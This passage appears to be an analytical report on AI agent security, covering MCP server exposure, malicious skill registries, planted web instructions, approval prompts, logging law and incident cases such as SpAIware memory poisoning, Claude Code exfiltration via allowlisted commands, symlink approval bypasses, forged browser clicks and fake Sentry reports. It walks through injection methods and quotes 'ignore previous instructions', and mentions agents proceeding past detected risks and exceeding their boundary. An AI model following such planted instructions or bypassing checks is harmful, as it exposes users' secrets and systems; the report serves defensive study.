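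| Does a hidden phrase change the model's behaviour? | Sometimes | No, but a monitor can block a forbidden call that the phrase triggers |
| Is the assistant lying to the clerk? | Sometimes, with false alarms | Only if the answer conflicts with a record |
| Why did the assistant recommend this supplier? | Possibly, after an audit | No |

Even perfect tools for reading weights wouldn't change the first two answers, because the email doesn't exist yet when the firm inspects the model, and the authority to pay comes from the firm's own decisions.

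Interface checks have the opposite weakness, because they can miss harm done through permitted calls. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant which of three quotes to accept, and the model has a hidden preference for one supplier. It recommends that supplier with a plausible reason, the clerk agrees, and the assistant pays the correct account without making a forbidden call. The models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to write insecure code pose the same problem, because a monitor that lets a programming agent edit a file will also let it add a vulnerability. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted but explicitly excludes deception and hallucination inside the model.

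The published scores can't show which approach prevents more harm, because the scanner's results are counts of poisoned models, while PACE's results on AgentDojo are counts of harmful actions. *Telling FIBS* comes closer to a direct comparison, since it tested probes and outside monitors on the same agents. But those monitors were language models judging the agent's steps, and the comparison did not include a program that enforces a policy using provenance records.

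Researchers could directly compare model scans with policy checks by planting a backdoor in an agent's model, then scanning the model before use and, separately, running the agent behind a policy check. They would count the harmful actions and the legitimate tasks that each method prevented. The result would depend largely on which harms they chose, because injected payment instructions favour the policy check and biased advice favours the scan.

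## Measurements of deployed agents

A firm choosing between model scans and policy checks would want to know how many deployed agents have either, and how often attackers target those agents. Most agents run inside companies that don't publish their logs, so researchers have mainly counted public tool servers, add-on registries and web pages, which they can reach from outside.

### Public MCP servers

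In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for MCP servers using Shodan and FOFA, two search engines for services exposed to the internet. Of 28,715 candidates, 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. About 41% of these let anyone use their tools without logging in, and 29% required a fixed token or key. The other 30% used OAuth, a standard way for a user to give a program limited access to an account.

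This method misses servers inside company networks, so it probably overstates how many businesses leave their tools open. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to a company's customer database with more than 5,000 records.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. The 119 were not a random sample, because the researchers considered only servers that let new clients register automatically and then had to exclude 316 that strict company access controls kept them from testing. The most common flaws were in automatic registration, so the result is weak evidence about servers without it.

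Padilla (2026) reports in *Exposed by Design* that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth and at one point calls them unauthenticated, but some required a token or key. In the one scan that counted servers with tools open to anyone, 106 of 464 (23%) had them. Padilla drew candidates from eleven sources, including code-hosting sites and package registries, and many came from individual developers. Of the servers confirmed on July 21, 42% had disappeared three days later.

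Padilla's program also reported "tool poisoning" on 47 of the 414 servers. It checked for suspicious wording in tool descriptions, tool lists that changed without notice, and servers that accepted a planted tool definition. Careless programming can also cause a server to fail these tests, so the 47 servers are not necessarily malicious.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure for security weaknesses in general, reporting them in 40% of 10,000 servers reviewed. Check Point sells products that address such weaknesses, and the percentage depends heavily on what its reviewers counted as a weakness.

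Official records contain far fewer cases. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed that 24 of 119 entries it examined in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities concerned MCP. Most were critical or high in severity, and most involved long-known types of flaws, such as letting an attacker run commands on the server. The catalogue includes only reported flaws, so the count is a minimum.

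### Descriptions that change after a review

A firm that reviews a server before connecting to it also needs to know how long the review stays current. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry over 89 days. Within 30 days, 3.3% of the descriptions had changed.

This doesn't measure how often servers alter what the model reads. The registry descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters. The model reads a separate description of each tool, which the server's operator can change without updating the registry. Bharti also couldn't tell malicious edits from routine ones.

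The study shows that past changes are a poor guide to which servers to check again. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description and repeating the review whenever the hash changes, with occasional checks of the whole registry. The purchasing firm could do the same with the tool descriptions its assistant receives.

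### Malicious skills

Several public registries distribute add-on skills for agents, and estimates of the malicious share differ by a factor of about a hundred. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March figure from Cisco, which sells security products, of over 800 malicious skills planted in the ClawHub registry by a single campaign, roughly 20% of the registry's contents.

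These figures can all be right because Cisco's covers one registry during a large campaign, while the lower ones cover broader collections. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that attackers often upload many skills at once and republish the same skill under new names. *MalSkillBench* (2026) traced most of its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. A registry can therefore contain hundreds of malicious listings that few people have installed.

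The lower figures are almost certainly undercounts, because people in such studies usually check only what a program has flagged. *MalSkillBench* tested a commercial scanner, Snyk Agent Scan, and found that 93% of the skills it flagged were malicious, but that it flagged only 29% of the malicious skills. Scanners for MCP servers can do worse. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), mcp-scan detected four of the 120 malicious servers built for the study.

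Registries' own screening also lets malicious skills through. *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 in three registries that already claimed to run security checks.

### Planted instructions on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest count of indirect prompt injections. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 snapshot from the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After they removed tutorials and news articles about the attack, 12,075 planted instructions remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of the internet-scanning services Shodan and Censys brought the total to 15,387, but those searches returned only pages that matched a phrase, so they can't provide a rate.

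About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and response headers. Few resembled the attack on the purchasing firm. The most common instruction told the model to return random numbers, and many others were meant to protect a site's content or reveal whether a visitor was an AI program. About 1,500 were meant to influence what models said about a product or company. Site operators had written 81% of the instructions in the archived pages.

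When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise a sample of these pages, the models followed the instructions embedded in them in 3.9% of runs on plain text and less often in other formats. The test involved no tools, so it doesn't show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

The search would miss instructions in unfamiliar wording or other languages, and instructions that a site shows only to AI agents. It also excluded pages behind a login and did not cover email, which is how the false account number reached the purchasing assistant.

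Google ran a similar search over several versions of Common Crawl and checked the matches with its Gemini model, then with human reviewers. It found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no count, so the starting number could have been very small.

### Detections in customer traffic

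Detections of long malicious prompts by Check Point's security products rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts examined, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly stable. Check Point considers the rise consistent with more indirect injection, because agents often process long documents and web pages.

The detector's alert rate is weaker evidence than a reviewed web page. An alert is not a confirmed attack, and a long prompt can also come from a user trying to get past a model's safety training. New customers or a revised detector could raise the rate even if attackers do nothing different. The customers chose to buy the product, so they may not resemble other companies.

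Planted memories have also appeared outside the laboratory. According to Check Point Research, Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" links, with 50 cases in total. A single click sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses seeking better recommendations, so someone searching for malware would have had no reason to check them.

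### The July 2026 revision of MCP

The version of MCP released on July 28, 2026 removes the opening exchange in which a client and server used to agree on a version and start a session. Each request now carries that information. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that a gateway, a program that relays requests to servers, can now route them by reading a header that names the type of request. A firm could place its policy check at the gateway, but the gateway would still have to read the arguments to identify the account a payment would go to.

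The revision also brings authorisation closer to OAuth practice. It leaves much of the remaining security work to developers:

- Deciding which calls to allow. Human approval remains only a recommendation, and the specification defines no policy for a client to enforce.
- Keeping an audit log. The specification recommends that clients log tool use. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, notes that the revision deprecates the protocol's own logging feature, which servers used to send log messages to clients.
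- Connecting related calls. Without sessions, a firm needs its own identifier to link the assistant's calls on Monday with those on Friday.
- Reviewing the tools that the agent will actually receive. A server can offer different tools to clients that declare different capabilities, so a reviewer and the agent may not see the same list.

Most public servers have not yet adopted the revision. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,000 of about 31,000 eligible entries in the official registry and contacted them in both October and November. Of the 549 entries whose protocol version they could identify in November, 73% supported only the older version, down from 80% in October. Many of the rest required a login or could not be reached.

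This is a better sample than a search-engine scan, but entries from the same operator tend to change together. Of the 27 entries that added the new version, 16 were under a single domain. Allowing for this, the November share could plausibly be between 59% and 82%. The sample also weights all servers equally, regardless of how many users they have.

### Permission systems in products

Commercial agents restrict what a model can do, but seldom with the kind of fixed policy that researchers test. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five of them and found that they relied mainly on asking the user to approve requests. Often the only alternative was to have a language model review the requests, and users had little or no control over how it decided.

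The coding agents GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI Codex let users approve a single action or grant a broader permission for a session or longer. Anthropic's Claude Code also has an Auto Mode. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Anthropic introduced it partly to reduce approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading approval prompts when there are too many.

Claude Code saves the commands a developer has approved in a local settings file. The file shows what the agent may do in future, but not what it has done. It can also leak secrets. Check Point searched about 46,500 published code packages and found that 428 included the file by accident. About one in 13 of those files contained working credentials.

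Microsoft's FIDES also has a deployed version. Its label check can use information about where an argument came from, which approval prompts in coding agents generally don't show.

Data on how many organisations enforce such controls is poor. Rallies' *Check Point Finds 78% AI Incidents and 51-Point Security Enforcement Gap* summarises a survey by Check Point, a vendor, in which 77% of enterprises had updated their AI security strategies but only 26% could enforce them. The survey covers AI security in general, so an enterprise in the 26% might control which chatbots its staff use but have no checks on its agents' tool calls.

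### How people respond to approval prompts

Problem reports suggest that many people approve agents' actions without examining them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any code.

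People write such reports when something goes wrong, so the reports can't show what share of all approvals is careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Some may have stopped approving each step and supervised the whole task instead. This works for an edit the user can undo, but a bank transfer may be final before anyone interrupts.

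A high approval rate would not prove that people are careless, because most requests are legitimate. To measure scrutiny, a researcher would have to mix known harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people refuse.

The design of a permission prompt limits how closely a user can check an agent's action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus, in its default setting, asked for permission without any context. Most other product prompts showed a raw command on one line. Gemini CLI and Microsoft's Agent Framework did better by explaining why an action might be risky. At the purchasing firm, a clerk who sees only "Allow this action?" has no account number to compare with the supplier's record.

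### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement was originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list does not include paying suppliers, so the purchasing firm probably has no logging duty under these rules.

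In the United States, the standards institute NIST is working on how to identify agents and control what they may access. In February, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to seek advice on a possible demonstration project. The paper imposes no duties. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it drew over 600 formal responses. NIST has since begun a series of posts on the subject. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on October 27.

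Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project aims for logs that trace each action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who authorized the agent. The table compares this aim with the Act's requirements.

| Rule or proposal | What to record | Would a log of tool calls be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems in general | Events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use; logs kept for at least six months | Perhaps, if the harm comes from tool calls; not if it comes from advice the model gives |
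| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it | Only if the log includes these details |
| NIST's proposed project | The agent that acted and the person who delegated the authority | Only if each entry identifies both |

None of these entries explicitly requires a record of which document supplied an argument. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's paper also leaves retrieval-augmented generation out of scope. So the firm could trace Friday's payment to the assistant and the clerk, as NIST intends, without knowing that the account number came from Monday's email.

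### Counting prevented harm

These figures don't show how often a check at an interface has prevented harm. A server without a login may never be attacked, and a planted instruction may never reach an agent that would follow it. Even a company's count of blocked calls would include false alarms, attacks that would have failed anyway and repeated attempts at the same action.

To estimate how much harm its checks prevent, a company would have to work out what each of a sample of blocked calls would have done. It would also have to examine some of the calls it allowed, to look for attacks the checks missed. A stronger test would introduce the checks to teams in random order and compare losses between teams with and without them, although serious losses may be too rare for a single company to detect a difference.

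If the purchasing firm's monitor had blocked Friday's payment, the log would show only a refused transfer. Someone would have to phone the supplier before the firm could count it as a prevented fraud.

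## Incident reports

The firm can learn little from a refused transfer but more from a successful attack, because investigators can go through the attack step by step and ask what would have stopped it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does this for eleven attacks that researchers published in 2024 and 2025, mostly on well-known products.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

The paper marks which of its five security principles each attack violated. The table gives the totals, with one example of each.

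| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | Devin, a coding agent, sent stored secrets to an attacker's server |
| Least privilege | 6 | A testing tool let Devin put its whole file system on the internet |
| Complete mediation | 3 | DeepSeek's chat service processed an encoded script that its input filter missed |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | Amp, another coding agent, could edit its own list of pre-approved commands |
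| Human weak link | 2 | A web page persuaded an agent to paste a command into a terminal |

The perfect score for information flow is weaker support for tracking where data comes from than it appears, because the definition of a violation nearly guaranteed it. The paper counts a violation when a secret leaks out or when an agent acts on instructions from an unknown source. All eleven attacks used prompt injection, and any successful prompt injection involves at least one of these.

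The other totals depend on judgement, and the paper's descriptions of the attacks don't always match its table. By those descriptions, seven attacks violated the principle of least privilege, four complete mediation, three tamper resistance and only one the human weak link.

None of the attacks required access to a model's weights. A hash check on the weights file would have passed every time, and a backdoor scan would have had nothing to find. However, the paper is limited by design to outsiders who attack through content, so its list can't show how often a poisoned model does harm.

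### A false memory in ChatGPT

One of the eleven is SpAIware, the attack on ChatGPT's memory that Dongol modelled. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on the blog of the security researcher Johann Rehberger, explains how it worked in the Mac app in 2024:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a document or web page that contains a planted instruction.
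2. ChatGPT obeys the instruction and saves a new one in its long-term memory, among its notes about the user.
3. The app loads that memory into every later conversation.
4. ChatGPT adds an invisible image to its replies. The image's web address points to the attacker's server and contains what the user has just written, so loading the image delivers the text to the attacker.

OpenAI already had a check for the last step. Since December 2023, ChatGPT's web version had used an OpenAI service to check whether an image's address was safe before displaying the image. But each app had to call the service itself, and the iPhone app didn't. The Mac and Android apps that followed in 2024 didn't either. This looks like a failure of complete mediation, although *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't mark it as one.

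The attacker's text entered through the retrieval interface and passed through the memory interface when ChatGPT saved it and again when the app loaded it. The app then leaked the user's words when it displayed images. A memory entry that named the document as its source would have revealed the false memory, and a log of image requests would have revealed the leak. The attack would have failed if ChatGPT had required the user's confirmation before saving text from a document as a memory, much as the memory firewall requires confirmation before a payment. It would also have failed if every app had loaded images only from approved addresses.

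Rehberger reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. A demonstration of the full attack followed in June, and OpenAI released a fix in September. The fix blocked the leak through images but did not stop documents from writing to memory. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) describes a similar demonstration on Gemini in February 2025.

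OpenAI's fix would not have helped the purchasing firm, whose loss involved no leak.

### A permitted command in Claude Code

Claude Code normally asks the developer before it runs a shell command. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger found a list of exceptions in the program's code in 2025 and asked Claude which of the listed commands could send data out. Claude found several, all ordinary tools for diagnosing network problems. When such a tool looks up an internet address, a server run by the address's owner receives the request, including any data written into the address. An instruction hidden in a source file could therefore make the agent read a secret key and send it to an attacker without asking the developer.

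The model's training gave some protection. Claude refused when Rehberger asked directly for the secret, and also when the address belonged to a service known for security testing. It complied once Rehberger disguised the request and chose a different address. The attack on Cursor, another of the eleven, also got past the model's safeguards after simple rewording.

The attack used two interfaces, one for reading files and one for running commands. To detect it, an investigator would need a log of each command with its full arguments, linked to the file that supplied the address and the one that supplied the key. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* reports that Claude Code's audit logging is off by default, so many users would have no such log.

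Rehberger proposed removing the diagnostic tools from the list, so that the developer would have to approve each use. An information-flow rule could be narrower, blocking only requests that contain data from a secrets file. Anthropic fixed the flaw within eleven days of the report. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), rates it 7.1 out of 10 for severity and lists no known exploitation.

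The fix for the 2025 flaw left a similar gap open. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, the agent's web-fetching tool treated all of Hugging Face's website as pre-approved, including pages an attacker could create. The affected versions begin before the one that fixed the 2025 flaw, so both gaps existed at the same time. Anthropic's office agent Cowork had the same weakness, because it let files be sent to an approved address but into a stranger's account.

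### Checks that were in place and failed

Several flaws disclosed in 2026 bypassed a check that the vendor had added to prevent that kind of problem. In July, the security company Wiz reported one that affected six coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Amazon Q Developer. A malicious project can contain a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file elsewhere on the computer. The developer approves what looks like a change to a file in the project, but the assistant changes the other file, which can give the attacker control of the machine. Wiz's *GhostApproval* says that the developer's approval becomes "a rubber stamp". A log of approvals would have misled an investigator, because it would have shown that the developer agreed to the change.

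Amazon Q changed the file without waiting for an answer, then offered to undo the change. In Wiz's test, the model's written reasoning correctly identified the link, but the model went ahead anyway. A monitor that read this reasoning could have raised an alarm, so this is one of the few cases here in which evidence from the model itself would have helped. But a short program that follows the link and shows the developer the real destination would be more reliable, because it works whether or not the model mentions the link. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it.

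In the same month, another company, Manifold Security, disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome, which lets Claude operate a user's browser. In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had limited other browser extensions to requesting tasks from a fixed set. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that Claude for Chrome waits for a click before starting one of these tasks but doesn't check whether a person made the click. Another extension can therefore fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, the May fix changed what an extension could request without restricting who could make the requests.

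By default, the user still has to approve the forged task, but with the "Act without asking" setting on, it runs silently. The Hacker News (2026) found the flaw still present in the version current in mid-July. The missing information was provenance in its simplest form, a record of whether the click came from the user or another program.

A third case involved plugin marketplaces, which let a firm use a hash to tie a plugin to one reviewed version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes research from September which found that four leading coding agents requested the reviewed version but never verified that the code they received matched it, so the hash provided no protection.

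### False error reports

Many companies use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their software. The key for sending a report is public by design, since it has to be part of the company's web pages. In June 2026, the security company Tenet showed that anyone could use this key to send a false report containing instructions formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report through the Model Context Protocol and may run the attacker's code with all the developer's permissions.

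Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that agentjacking worked 85% of the time across popular agents, including some told to ignore untrusted data. Ordinary security software detected nothing, because each step looked like the developer's own work. Tenet counted 2,388 organisations with usable keys as possible targets, not as victims.

The test came closer to a real attack than most demonstrations do. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on the false reports in controlled testing. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes them as assistants at more than 100 companies and says they ran Tenet's harmless test code. Sentry responded with a content filter, which has the same weakness as any filter that judges text by its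 wording.

The false report is a stranger's text arriving through a trusted tool, and Louck describes the same problem for memory. A label check that trusts everything from Sentry would therefore let the attack through. A check that labels the text of each report as untrusted would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from running code to fix a genuine error unless the developer approved it.

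### A planted file in a Downloads folder

The case reported in October began with a real attacker. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's monitoring software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a package known to be malicious. The agent was following instructions in a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give an agent standing instructions for a project, and the agent reads them when it starts work in a folder. This file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to change its own configuration and install the package.

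Nobody could establish how the file got into the folder. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file there without a click, but not that this had happened. A record of which program created the file, and from which web address, might have settled the question. The line between intended behavior and a flaw is less clear than Forever suggests. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to repair, because an agent that follows the instructions in its folder is working as intended. But in February, *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) had reported that configuration files in an untrusted project could make Claude Code run commands, and Anthropic worked with Donenfeld and Vanunu to fix those flaws.

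Forever then ran the attacker's file on an isolated machine. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, an article by VPNLab.io, reports that the attack succeeded over 90% of the time on OpenAI's Codex. It also reports that Claude Code had been started in the Downloads folder more than 1,300 times on customers' machines. Websites can write to that folder, but the count doesn't measure how often the agent found a malicious file there.

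The check that succeeded matched a known package from a campaign that researchers had already documented. It had no information about the file's origin, and it might well have allowed a new package from the same attacker.

### Demonstrations and real harm

Researchers caused nearly all of these failures themselves so they could report them. The file in the Downloads folder was an attempted attack that a check stopped before any code ran. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went beyond their intended boundary and compromised real systems, with no outside attacker directing them.

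Collections of incidents can blur the difference between attacks and research findings. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and a program generates its summaries from news articles. The entry on Gemini's memory has "Hackers Exploit" in its title, although it describes a demonstration by researchers. Another OECD entry, *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026), also reports the discovery of a flaw. Counting every entry as an attack would overstate the harm, and the monitor would miss a theft that no newspaper reported.

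The published cases are also a selected group. Ten of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* come from Rehberger's blog, which the paper lists among its authors' affiliations, so one person's interests and skills largely determined which products and methods the list covers. Most of the 2026 flaws were found by security companies, which have a reason to publicise problems their products address. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, makes this point about Forever and adds that nobody has independently checked its figures.

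Researchers mostly publish attacks that work and seldom write up an attempt that a policy check blocks on the first try, so a list of published failures will contain many broken checks however well checks perform in general. Such a list can show where checks are needed, but not what share of attacks they stop.

### Rules written after the attack

An investigator who knows how an attack worked can nearly always name a rule that would have stopped it. It is harder to tell what else the rule would have blocked. The table gives one possible rule for each of six cases, along with ordinary work the rule could interrupt.

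| Case | Rule | Ordinary work affected |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | Save nothing from a document without confirmation | Remembering a booking from a travel document |
| Claude Code's permitted commands | Ask before every network diagnosis | Routine connection checks |
| Symbolic links | Refuse changes outside the project folder | Projects that share files through links |
| Claude for Chrome | Accept only clicks made by the user | Almost none |
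| False error reports | Run no code after reading text from outsiders | Fixing a genuine error |
| Downloads folder | Ignore instruction files found there | A genuine project unpacked there |

The rule for Claude for Chrome is easy to recommend because legitimate users would hardly notice it, but the rule for error reports would remove much of the reason for connecting the agent to Sentry. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a similar tradeoff for the attack in which a web page got an agent to paste a command into a terminal. It suggests requiring the user's consent for any such copying, but acknowledges that this would limit the agent and leave the user to decide which instructions are safe.

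A fairer test would fix the rules first and then try them on later attacks and on ordinary sessions. The cases allow a rough version of this. After the 2025 attack on Amp, the obvious rule was to stop agents from editing their own security settings without human approval. In October 2026, the file in the Downloads folder contained instructions for the agent to change its configuration, so that rule might have stopped the agent there, even if the package had been new. The Claude Code flaw of 2025 suggested a rule that agents ask before network diagnosis, which would not have stopped attacks that used forged clicks or symbolic links. Choosing these matches is a judgement made in hindsight, and nobody has run the rules on the affected products.

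The purchasing firm's loss would probably never appear in a collection of AI incidents, because its bank would record it as ordinary invoice fraud. Nobody would know that an agent had been involved unless someone traced the account number back to the assistant's note.
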